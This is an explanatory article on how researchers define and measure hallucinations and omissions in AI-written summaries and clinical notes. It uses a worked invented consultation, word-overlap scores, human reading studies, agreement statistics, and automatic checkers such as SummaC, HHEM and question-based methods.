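# Measuring factual errors in AI-written summaries, citations and clinical notes

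## What counts as a factual error when there is no answer key

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write a great deal of text that people rely on without checking it against its source, including summaries of articles, lists of references and notes of medical consultations. Some of that text is wrong, and researchers in computer science and medicine have spent years trying to measure how much. A large part of the difficulty is deciding what to compare the text with.

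If a model is asked for the capital of Australia, a marker can grade the reply against one stored answer, Canberra. Summaries are harder to grade because ten competent people who summarise the same article will write ten different summaries, all of which may be accurate. A researcher can store one human-written version as a "reference text" and mark outputs by how closely they match it, but one version can't include every acceptable wording. In *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, a study of LLMs that extract symptoms from patient notes, the marking scheme counted "Denies dyspnea" as an invention. The phrase was in the patient's note, but the annotators had marked only "negative shortness of breath", which means the same thing.

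Without an answer key, evaluators can check an output against its source (the article, transcript or patient record it is supposed to be based on) or against real-world facts.

### Faithfulness, factuality and hallucination

An output is faithful if its source supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true, whether or not the source supports it. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a news item that misprints the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as *1988*. A summary that repeats the misprint is faithful but not factual, while correcting it to "1989" without comment makes the summary factual but no longer faithful.

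"Hallucination" usually means content that the source, or the world, does not support, but studies define its limits differently. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, consider a summary hallucinated if any part of it is not supported by the input document. Paraphrases and inferences from the document count as supported. Many later studies adopted this definition. The paper separates "intrinsic" hallucinations, which misrepresent information in the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which add information from elsewhere. Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, illustrate both with an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary of it would contain an intrinsic hallucination if it said the regulator rejected the vaccine, and an extrinsic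 one if it added that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, since readers can't tell from the article alone whether that is true.

Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus on whether adding true information that isn't in the source should count as an error. They thought such additions acceptable where they make a better summary, and pointed out that a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game. Medical raters have been stricter. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, a study of calls about heart-attack patients, an LLM inferred hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that liver disease causes, from a confused mental state and a history of cirrhosis. Both were mentioned on the call, but no one had made that diagnosis. The raters did not report such inferences as inaccurate, but they labelled them hallucinations.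 The stricter rule seems right for a medical record, because the next doctor will assume that a colleague made the diagnosis.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) defines an omission in a clinical note as information that the encounter established but the note fails to record. Errors that add or alter information are called commission errors. Some definitions of faithfulness cover both. *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025) describes a faithful summary as one that does not add, omit or contradict information. Taken literally, this definition would rule out every summary, since summaries are meant to leave things out. It is clearer to judge faithfulness by what the output contains and to count omissions of important information separately. Reviewers then have to decide what was important, and they can reasonably disagree.

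A few studies use a different standard. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which concerns discharge instructions for hospital patients, defines hallucination and omission by comparison with the human-written reference text, so a correct instruction can count as a hallucination if the human author left it out. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, published hallucination rates in the field range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Because definitions differ so much, that range should not be read as a ranking of models.

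### A worked consultation

Here is an invented telephone consultation, in six lines:

1. The patient describes two weeks of burning pain behind the breastbone after meals.
2. The doctor asks about allergies, and the patient reports a rash from penicillin.
3. The doctor thinks the cause is possibly acid reflux.
4. The doctor prescribes omeprazole, 20 mg once a day.
5. The doctor will book a blood test for next week.
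6. The patient grumbles that the clinic's line was busy all morning.

And here is the note that an imaginary AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the record, produces from it:

> Two weeks of burning pain behind the breastbone after meals. Abdomen soft on examination. Diagnosis: acid reflux. Blood test done and omeprazole 20 mg once a day prescribed.

It reads well, and it contains four errors.

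| In the note | In the consultation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Abdomen soft on examination | No examination took place | Commission error: adds an invented finding |
| Diagnosis: acid reflux | Possibly acid reflux | Commission error: contradicts the source by turning a possibility into a fact |
| Blood test done | Blood test to be booked for next week | Commission error: contradicts the source by recording a plan as done |
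| Nothing about allergies | Rash from penicillin | Omission |

The busy telephone line is missing too, but no reviewer would call that an error.

All four have counterparts in the output of real products. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations. On one telephone call, the clinician said that an examination would normally come next but was not possible, yet the note had a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. Another note recorded a heart tracing as done that day when reception had not yet arranged it. A choice between two antibiotics was recorded as two issued prescriptions. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note included a new prescription and no allergy status.

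The labels are less firm than they look in a table. The invented abdominal finding is an addition if one considers only the words of the call, but a contradiction if one reasons that nobody can feel an abdomen by telephone. The unqualified diagnosis of reflux may turn out to be correct, which would make it factual but still unfaithful, because the doctor did not commit to it. The note could also have said that the patient had no known allergies. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". They counted this as one of 36 commission errors, compared with 10 omissions, in 2,160 items of information. A clinician who reads "nil known" may be less likely to ask about allergies than one who finds the entry blank.

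### Why word overlap misses these errors

For years the standard way to score a summary was to count the words it shared with a reference text. The best-known score of this kind, ROUGE, dates from 2004. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) describes the common variants as comparing single words (ROUGE-1) or pairs of adjacent words (ROUGE-2). These scores balance the share of the output that appears in the reference against the share of the reference that appears in the output. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side.

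Suppose the reference is "Start omeprazole 20 mg once a day for four weeks", which has ten words. An output that changes only "20 mg" to "200 mg" shares nine of them, for a ROUGE-1 score of 0.90. A correct rewording, "Prescribed four weeks of daily omeprazole at 20 mg", shares only five and scores 0.53. The gap is wider when the score is based on word pairs, with 0.78 for the tenfold overdose and 0.24 for the correct rewording.

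Dropping a "not" barely lowers a ROUGE score. Wang and colleagues compare "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" with "I am not writing my paper in Vancouver". The sentences mean opposite things, but their ROUGE-1 score is 0.93 because the formula gives every word equal weight, while a factual error is often in just one word.

The reference text may also be a poor standard of faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, including those written by the BBC's journalists. In 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. This happened because the dataset used each article's introductory sentence as the summary and the rest as the source, so a detail that appeared only in the introduction counted as unsupported even though the journalist hadn't made it up. A model trained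 to imitate such summaries learns to add details that are not in its source.

The same researchers compared automatic scores with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness. The three ROUGE variants had correlations between 0.16 and 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. BERTScore, which matches words by similarity of meaning instead of spelling, reached 0.19. Gabriel and colleagues (2020) ran a more controlled test in *GO FIGURE* and concluded that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L do not measure factual inconsistency accurately across different kinds of text. Newer automatic checkers, such as entailment models and LLM judges, mostly compare the output with the source itself.

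### Units of counting

The error rate of the invented note depends on the unit counted. It is 100% per document and 75% per sentence, since three of the four sentences contain an error. A "claim" is the smallest statement that a reader can check by itself, and the note has about seven: three about the pain and one each for the examination, the diagnosis, the blood test and the prescription. Three are wrong, or 43%. A reviewer who split the prescription into drug, dose and frequency would count nine claims, and the rate for the same note would fall to 33%.

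None of these rates reflects that the note leaves out the allergy. An omission doesn't appear in any sentence or claim in the output, so its rate needs a denominator from the source. Here, the note omits one of the source's six lines. Many studies instead report omissions as a share of all errors, which here is one in four, or 25%. That share is easy to misread because it can increase when the software improves. If the software's makers fixed the three commission errors but not the omission, the share would rise to 100%.

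Rates per sentence and per document can describe the same output and leave very different impressions. Suppose 1.5% of sentences are wrong, and that an error in one sentence makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely. Each sentence then has a 0.985 chance of being clean. The chance that all 25 sentences of a note are clean is 0.985 multiplied by itself 25 times:

0.985²⁵ ≈ 0.685

The other 31.5% of notes contain at least one error. At 50 sentences the figure is 53%.

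Errors are concentrated in fewer notes than they would be if they were independent, because a badly heard recording tends to spoil several sentences at once. Fox and colleagues, who used AI models to find and vet the three scribes' errors, ended with 618 findings in 565 notes. Merging repeat detections left roughly 265 distinct errors. Scattered at random, these would appear in about 37% of the notes, but they appeared in 31%. The clustering is stronger in the results of *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used 327 samples to test a system that turns nurses' dictation into structured notes. On average, 2.51% of a note's claims lacked support in the transcript, but only 7.95% of notes had any such claim, so in the affected notes about a third of the claims were unsupported on average.

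Even within one study, error rates can mislead when their denominators differ. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from mock consultations. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which sells this kind of software. They reported a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, which makes omissions look a little over twice as common. But the hallucination rate is 191 of 12,999 sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is 1,712 of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, which include a good deal of ordinary talk that lowers the rate. By raw count, there were about nine omitted sentences for every hallucinated one. Even that comparison is rough, since a patient may spread one fact over several sentences. The 1.47% also doesn't show how many notes were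 affected, because the 191 sentences could be in a handful of notes or in as many as 191 of the 450 (42%).

### Severity, and the checker's own mistakes

Errors also differ in how much they can harm a patient. In the invented note, the missing penicillin allergy could lead to a dangerous prescription, and "blood test done" could mean that nobody books the test. Asgari and colleagues called an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. By that definition, 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84.

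Other studies use finer scales. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) used a scale from 1 to 5 on 356 drafts from real visits. Omissions affected 18% of the drafts and hallucinations 11.5%. Grades 4 and 5 mean potentially serious harm if no clinician corrects the draft. At those grades, omissions affected 2% of drafts (seven) and hallucinations 2.5% (nine), too few to say which kind of error is worse.

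All of these counts depend on a person or a program noticing the errors, and both can miss real errors or flag correct items. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that a checker catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that it wrongly flags. For example, if 15 of 1,000 sentences are wrong, a checker with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% will catch 12 of the errors but also flag about 49 of the 985 correct sentences. Counting flags would then give an error rate of 6.1%, about four times the true 1.5%, and about four in five flags would be false. A researcher who knows both of the checker's rates can correct for this. Without them, the researcher can't tell whether the 6.1% came from this scribe and checker or from a much worse scribe and a much better checker.

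## Studies in which people read the outputs and mark the errors

The most direct way to find errors in a generated text is to have people who know the subject compare it with its source and mark what is wrong. Researchers also test automatic checkers against these marks, so any weakness in the reading affects those tests too.

### How a reading study works

A team first chooses the texts the model will work from. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, drew 100 visits at random from about 200,000 at a San Francisco emergency department and had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 summarise the doctor's note from each. They wrote the prompt and trained the readers on a separate random 100 visits, so the prompt was not tuned to the notes used in the test. Asgari and colleagues used far fewer cases, running each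 of 18 set-ups, most of them different prompts for GPT-4, on 25 mock consultations. Random real visits are better for estimating how often errors occur in a hospital, while repeated runs on a few consultations are better for comparing prompts.

The team then writes a scheme for classifying errors. Williams and colleagues used three labels. They called a statement an inaccuracy if the doctor's note contradicted it, and a hallucination if the correct version appeared nowhere in the note. An omission was a detail the reader thought was relevant but that was missing from the summary. Asgari and colleagues divided hallucinations into fabrications (43% of the total), negations of something established in the consultation (about 30%), mixed-up topics (17%) and unsupported statements about causes (10%). The negations worried Asgari's team most, because they mostly appeared in the patient's care plan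 and contradicted what the doctor had said.

Readers have to look for both invented and missing information. In Asgari and colleagues' study, 50 doctors compared every sentence of the note with the transcript to find hallucinations, and every sentence of the transcript with the note to find clinically relevant omissions. Software highlighted the closest matching sentences in the other document. The doctors had passed a short online test and were paid £5 a note. An average note had 29 sentences and its transcript 110, which is a lot to read for £5, so some of the reading was probably quick.

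In both studies, two doctors read each text. In Williams and colleagues' study, the doctors were training in emergency medicine. They discussed their disagreements and turned to a senior physician if they could not settle them. In the other study, disagreements were settled by a senior clinician from the in-house team at Tortus AI, which employed the authors and whose chief executive was one of them. The marks may well be right, but the clinician who decided every disputed sentence had a stake in a low error rate.

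Some studies also grade the harm that errors could cause. Asgari and colleagues separated major errors from minor ones, then rated the major ones for likelihood and consequence on a grid adapted from the rules for medical devices. Williams and colleagues had one emergency physician score each GPT-4 error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). The mean was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more. In the worst error, which scored 6, GPT-4 filled a gap in an anonymised note by writing that the patient had vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. A low average is a poor measure of the risk from rare errors like this one.

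### Early work on news

Researchers developed this method on news articles. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) sorted errors more finely than Maynez and colleagues' earlier study of BBC summaries. Its categories included the wrong person, the wrong action and a wrong link between two statements. The systems in both studies are obsolete, so their error rates are only of historical interest. The error categories remain more useful, as does the practice of marking the exact words that are wrong, which is also used in the FaithBench collection of summaries by more recent models.

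The problem that Maynez and colleagues found in the BBC journalists' own summaries also appears in other news data. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) cites a manual review of a second BBC collection, in which 37% of the human-written English summaries contained information that a reader could not infer from the article. A model's error rate is hard to interpret without the error rate of people doing the same job.

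### What readers have found in clinical text

Asgari and colleagues' overall rates, 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions, are averages over very different set-ups. In one, GPT-4 had to extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. This set-up produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with 9 for an ordinary structured prompt, and accounted for 28% of all the hallucinations in the study. One of the best prompts produced 3 hallucinations in 25 notes and no major omissions.

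In one of the 18 set-ups, clinicians wrote the notes instead of a model, and the readers found slightly more hallucinations in them than in GPT-4's notes but fewer omissions. This fits badly with the paper's headline claim that its refined prompts brought major errors below the rates reported for human note-takers. That comparison relies on an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, whose readers found one error and four omissions in the average human-written note. One of Asgari and colleagues' two best set-ups had 10 major and 74 minor omissions in 25 notes, or 3.4 a note, which is not much below four. The rate is ten times lower than in the earlier study only if the minor omissions are left out, which gives 0.4 a note. The two studies also used different readers.

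Williams and colleagues' results look much worse. Of GPT-4's 100 emergency summaries, 42 contained a hallucination, 47 an omission and 10 an inaccuracy, and only 33 had no errors. The most common hallucination, with 15 cases, was an invented replacement for words the hospital had blacked out to protect the patient's identity. This would be unlikely in ordinary use, where the model would see the full note. Many of the others were follow-up appointments or advice about when to return that the doctor had not written down, though the readers often considered them appropriate for the patient. When the researchers excluded these three kinds of hallucination, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

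Williams also led *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), in which 22 physicians read summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (Hudon, 2026) reports that GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.23 hallucinations per summary and the doctors 0.31, but the model made about twice as many omissions (1.75 versus 0.86). Because the same blinded readers judged both, this study is better evidence of how models compare with doctors than any comparison between separate studies.

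Omissions were also the most common error in two other studies. According to Fox and colleagues, Kernberg and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts of encounters, and 86.3% of the errors were omissions. Grolleau and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a Stanford hospital ward. Every night it drafted a summary of each patient's stay, and the researchers emailed the drafts to the physicians, who could use them or not. TechTarget reports that 11 physicians took part over ten weeks and gave feedback on 100 drafts. They found hallucinations in 2 drafts, inaccuracies in 20 and omissions in 25. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm and that one was likely to cause moderate harm.

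These physicians chose which drafts to comment on, and they commented on 40% of the drafts they had used but only 7% of those they had not. If they tended to reject the worse drafts, the true error rates are higher than the reported ones. A busy physician deciding whether to use a draft is also likely to notice fewer errors than a paid reader checking it sentence by sentence.

### Why the rates are so far apart

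Hudon lists several of these results in one table column, as 1.47%, 42%, "0.23 per narrative" and "2/100 summaries". Converting them to errors per document makes them easier to compare.

| Study | Model | Hallucinations as reported | Per document | Omissions as reported | Per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1.47% of note sentences | 0.42 | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 3.8 |
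| Williams and colleagues, emergency visits | GPT-4 | 42% of summaries | 0.48 | 47% of summaries | 0.64 |
| Williams and colleagues, hospital stays | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.23 per account | 0.23 | 1.75 per account | 1.75 |
| Grolleau and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% of summaries | at least 0.02 | 25% of summaries | at least 0.25 |

The two studies found almost the same number of hallucinations per document. Their figures, 1.47% and 42%, differ by a factor of nearly 30 almost entirely because one study divided by the number of sentences and the other by the number of summaries.

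Omissions are harder to compare. Asgari and colleagues counted missing transcript sentences, while Williams and colleagues' readers listed only the missing details they thought a summary of the visit needed. What belongs in a note also depends on who will read it, so the two counts can't be converted to a single scale.

Different definitions explain part of the gap between Grolleau and colleagues' 2% hallucination rate and the 42% rate for emergency visits. The emergency summaries had many hallucinations and few inaccuracies, while the Stanford drafts had the reverse. Combining the two labels reduces the difference from about twentyfold to about twofold, with at least one such error in 42% to 52% of the emergency summaries and 20% to 22% of the Stanford drafts. Clinicians also apply the labels differently. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of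 simulated primary-care records, clinicians found 11 errors in AI-written summaries and called only one a hallucination. That summary said the doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's diabetes control was worsening, but the record showed that the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the lower dose. Williams and colleagues' readers would have called this an inaccuracy because the correct reason was in the record.

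Better models probably account for some of the remaining difference. The clearest evidence is a comparison within the emergency study, which used the same notes, prompt and error scheme for both models. The share of summaries with inaccuracies fell from 36% with GPT-3.5 to 10% with GPT-4, and the share with hallucinations fell from 64% to 42%. Omissions barely fell, from 50% to 47%. Prompts can matter even more. With the same model, Asgari and colleagues' worst set-up produced 18 times as many hallucinations as one of their best. All the GPT models here are now old, so their error rates should not be applied to current products, which also differ in prompts and software.

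### Findings stated too broadly

Suppose a paper reports that a drug reduced pain in 60 adults with arthritis over eight weeks, and a summary of it says, "The drug reduces arthritis pain." The summary's claim covers arthritis patients in general, including children and people who take the drug for years, whom the trial did not study. A reader looking for invented facts would probably not mark the sentence as an error, because the drug, the disease and the direction of the effect are all in the paper.

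Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared models' summaries with the original scientific texts and found that most of the models broadened findings in this way, even when told to be accurate. Such a summary is unfaithful because the source does not support the wider claim, but whether a reading study counts it as an error depends on the error scheme. None of Asgari and colleagues' four kinds of hallucination fits it well, and a reader who checks only whether each detail appears somewhere in the source has no reason to mark it. Summaries can therefore have a low hallucination rate and still routinely overstate what a study found.

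### How far readers agree

If two qualified people mark the same text and find different errors, the reported rate depends on whom the researchers recruited. To check for this, studies often report the percentage of items on which readers gave the same verdict. Before any discussion, pairs of readers in Williams and colleagues' study agreed 95.8% of the time on inaccuracies, 93.6% on hallucinations and 91.9% on omissions.

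These percentages are less impressive than they look, because errors were rare in the sections the readers judged. The readers judged ten sections of each summary separately, and the published significance test is consistent with counting errors by section. GPT-4's 100 summaries had 64 omissions in 1,000 sections, or 6.4%. Two readers who each flagged 6.4% of sections at random would agree on 88% of them, nearly always because neither had flagged the section.

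Statisticians allow for this with a coefficient of the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two common versions, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, calculate chance agreement differently. For kappa, it is the agreement two readers would reach if they flagged items at random at their usual rates, which is 0.88 here. For AC1, it is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the readers flag. The reasoning is that people guess only on difficult items, and that there can't be many of those when almost every item gets the same label. With π at 0.064, chance agreement is only 0.12.

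The same verdicts on omissions therefore give a kappa of about 0.3 and an AC1 of about 0.9. The readers agreed about the many clean sections, which makes AC1 high, but they often disagreed about the few flagged ones, which makes kappa low. If each reader flagged 6.4% of sections and they disagreed on 8.1%, then both flagged the same section in only about 2.4% of cases, so when one marked an omission, the other marked one in the same section a little over a third of the time. This is a rough estimate, since the readers may have flagged more sections at first than they kept after discussion, but it is still more useful to a user of the study than "91.9% agreement".

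*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives a more extreme illustration. Clinicians label five of 100 notes unsafe, and an automatic judge misses all five and flags five others. They agree only that the other 90 are safe. Kappa is −0.05, but AC1 is 0.89.

A high AC1 is therefore weak evidence that readers find the same errors, but a low one is a clear sign that they often disagree. For a yes-or-no question, AC1's term for chance agreement can't exceed 0.5, so an AC1 of 0.2 means that two readers gave the same verdict on at most 60% of items, compared with the 50% expected from tossing coins.

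Experts can disagree substantially even with shared instructions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* also describes an audit of 124 urology consultations, in which three academic urologists used the same guidelines and transcripts to decide which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. Their agreement was only "slight to fair", terms that usually cover coefficients from 0 to 0.4. As a result, the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's answers the researchers treated as correct. Readers may also agree that a note contains a hallucination but mark different words. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), kappa for the marked words was moderate and was based on only ten notes that two people had labelled.

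Overall quality scores can be less reliable still. According to Fox and colleagues, a 2017 study had people rate 220 emergency notes twice on a standard quality scale, the PDQI-9, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.07. Yet *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, an evaluation of the company Suki's AI scribe, reports high agreement on a modified version of the scale in three of five specialties, with moderate agreement on some criteria in paediatrics and cardiology. The two studies used different statistics. Suki's evaluation compared the spread of the readers' ratings with the spread expected from random scoring. Two readers who gave every note full marks would agree perfectly by that measure, even though their scores would be the same for good and bad notes.

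Written rules seem to help with grading harm. In Fox and colleagues' work on scribes, two clinicians split 32 errors between them and graded each on a written severity scale. AI models had graded the same errors on the same scale, but the clinicians did not see those grades. The clinicians' grades matched the models' on 25 errors and were within one grade on the rest. Because the two clinicians graded different errors, this does not show how closely they would have agreed with each other.

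Disagreement about omissions is the hardest to remove because some of it is reasonable. One doctor may want every normal finding in a discharge summary, while another wants half a page. A senior colleague can choose the final label, but the choice may reflect that colleague's taste. If researchers publish the separate marks as well as the final ones, others can see how much the error rate depends on the colleague's choices.

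### Errors that every reader misses

Readers who agree perfectly may still have missed errors. A senior clinician who rules only on disputed items never considers an error that both readers missed. If each of two readers catches 70% of errors and they miss errors independently, together they will miss 9%, or 25% if each catches only half. The share is larger if readers tend to miss the same subtle errors.

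Using a public collection of mock consultations, Moramarco and colleagues reported one error and four omissions per human-written note. When Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 53 clinician-written notes from the same collection with their transcripts, the models flagged an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note. The models may have flagged too much, or the human readers may have missed a lot. These counts can't show which, because nobody knows how many errors the notes contain.

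Reading studies are more reliable when they compare two models or prompts using the same readers, texts and rules. If the readers miss a similar share of errors in each, the ranking can be right even though both measured error rates are too low. The results are harder to apply to other hospitals. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only two of which tested their systems on data from an institution that was not involved in developing them. To find out what share of errors the readers catch, researchers have to insert known errors into the text and count how many the readers report.

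## How automatic checkers work

Having two doctors check each of a million notes would cost £10 million at the rate Asgari and colleagues paid, so researchers have written programs to do the checking. Qi and colleagues reviewed 105 of these programs, and five basic methods recur. This table shows our predictions for how each method would do on the four errors in the invented scribe's note.

| Method | Invented examination | "Possibly" dropped from the diagnosis | Planned blood test recorded as done | Missing penicillin allergy |
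|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, partly by luck | No |
| Questions and answers | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Only with questions drawn from the source |
| Claim checking | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Only with a list of required facts |
| LLM judge | Yes | Probably | Yes | Only if the instruction mentions omissions, and not reliably |
| Repeated samples | Only if other drafts lack it | Only if other drafts keep "possibly" | Only if other drafts differ | No |

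These are predictions from how the methods work, not test results.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two pieces of text and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers train these models on large collections of labelled pairs of texts, mostly single sentences. To check a summary, they use the source as the first text and the summary as the second.

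Early automatic checkers compared the whole source with the whole summary and did little better than guessing. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attributed this to the length of the texts. In their example, the article doesn't support the last sentence of a three-sentence summary. An entailment model still gave a 0.91 probability that the article implied the summary when it compared the full texts. When it compared one pair of sentences at a time, it scored the unsupported sentence no higher than 0.04 against any sentence in the article.

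SummaC therefore scores every sentence of the output against every sentence of the source. Here is the result for the invented consultation, with made-up scores:

| Line of the consultation | Burning pain | Abdomen soft | Diagnosis: acid reflux | Blood test done and omeprazole prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pain after meals | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2. Rash from penicillin | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
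| 3. Possibly acid reflux | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 4. Omeprazole prescribed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 5. Blood test to be booked | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 6. Telephone line busy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Highest score** | **0.98** | **0.02** | **0.55** | **0.20** |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest score in each column, since one supporting sentence is enough, and averages those scores. The note gets 0.44. The invented examination scores 0.02 because no line implies it. "Possibly acid reflux" doesn't imply "acid reflux", so a good model should give that pair a low score. A weaker model may score it highly because the two phrases share their most important words.

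The last sentence rightly gets a low score, but partly for the wrong reason, which is that it combines facts from two lines and no single line implies both. A correct version, "Blood test to be booked and omeprazole 20 mg once a day prescribed", could score just as badly. Laban and colleagues tried splitting the source into two-sentence blocks to help with such cases. Here the blocks would be lines 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, which would still separate the prescription in line 4 from the blood test in line 5.

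The missing allergy has no column, so it can't lower the score. A row of low numbers isn't enough to identify an important omission, because the rows for the allergy and the busy telephone line both contain only low numbers, and only the allergy belongs in a medical record.

Longer texts cause two more problems. First, averaging can hide a bad sentence, since a 25-sentence note with 24 scores of 0.98 and one of 0.02 still averages 0.94. Using the lowest score instead would reveal the bad sentence, but a single mistake by the model could then give a good note a low score. Second, keeping the highest score in each column is risky when the source is long. If an irrelevant source sentence has a 1% chance of getting a high score by mistake, then with 110 sentences, the average length of Asgari and colleagues' transcripts, each unsupported sentence in the note has a 67% chance of at least one such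 mistake. SummaC's second version reduces this risk by using all the scores in a column. It sorts them into 50 bands and applies a small trained formula to the number of scores in each band.

Comparing every summary sentence with every source sentence takes time. An average note in Asgari and colleagues' study had 29 sentences, and checking it against its source means comparing 3,190 pairs. On news articles, SummaC checked about 430 documents a minute on one graphics processor. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) ran an entailment model on a laptop and at first gave it only the first 800 characters of each source. The typical source had about 3,500, so the model missed about three-quarters of the text, and its verdicts on summaries were barely better than chance. Scoring each sentence against every 800-character chunk worked better but required about 20 times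 as many model runs.

A widely used checker of this kind is HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, from the AI company Vectara. According to Vectara's documentation, the company trained the first version on entailment data and then on texts labelled for factual consistency. HHEM scores an output against its source from 0 to 1, and users normally treat anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. In an example from Vectara, the source is "The capital of France is Berlin" and the output is "The capital of France is Paris". HHEM scores the output 0.01 because the source doesn't support it, even though it is true.

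The first version of HHEM could process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) for both texts together. The free HHEM-2.1-Open has no fixed limit and takes about 1.5 seconds to process 2,000 tokens on an ordinary computer. The commercial HHEM-2.3, which also powers the company's public leaderboard, works in 11 languages.

HHEM gives each output a single score, so it can miss an error in a long one. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) found in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* that HHEM caught 67% of hallucinated answers to questions but only 32% of hallucinated summaries, in which most sentences were usually correct. They then broke summaries into segments, retrieved the relevant part of the source for each and flagged the summary if any segment scored low. This caught 54% of hallucinated summaries, but the false-alarm rate rose from 21% to 31%, and the extra retrieval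 took about eight hours, compared with ten minutes for HHEM alone. The invented note would probably fail HHEM's test because three of its four sentences are wrong, but a 25-sentence note with the same three errors might pass.

### Question-based checkers

A question about a faithful summary should have the same answer in the summary as in the source. Wang and colleagues built one of the first checkers on this idea in 2020. *TRUE* (2022) describes the usual steps. One program picks phrases from the output and writes a question that each phrase answers. A second program answers the question from the source, or returns "no answer". A third compares the two answers. For the invented note, the results might be:

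| Phrase in the note | Question | Answer from the consultation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | What dose of omeprazole did the doctor prescribe? | 20 mg | Match |
| soft | How did the abdomen feel on examination? | No answer | Error found |
| acid reflux | What is the diagnosis? | possibly acid reflux | Near match |
| blood test | What test did the patient have? | blood test | Match, wrongly |

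The invented examination is easy to catch because a question about it has no answer in the source, and *QAFactEval* (2021) scores such questions zero. The error in the diagnosis is likely to pass. The second program may return only "acid reflux", and even if it returns "possibly acid reflux", the two phrases score 0.8 out of 1 if the third program measures shared words. The error about the blood test is likely to pass too, because the question is which test the patient had, not whether the test has happened. "Has the patient had a blood test yet?" would expose the error, but a program that builds questions around phrases such as "blood test" may never produce that question.

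Word overlap is less misleading here than in ROUGE because the checker compares only the disputed words. In the earlier example, changing 20 mg to 200 mg left a ROUGE-1 score of 0.90 for the whole sentence. Comparing only the doses gives 0.5, because they share one of their two words ("mg"), and requiring an exact match would give zero. A reviewer can also see from a failed question which words to check.

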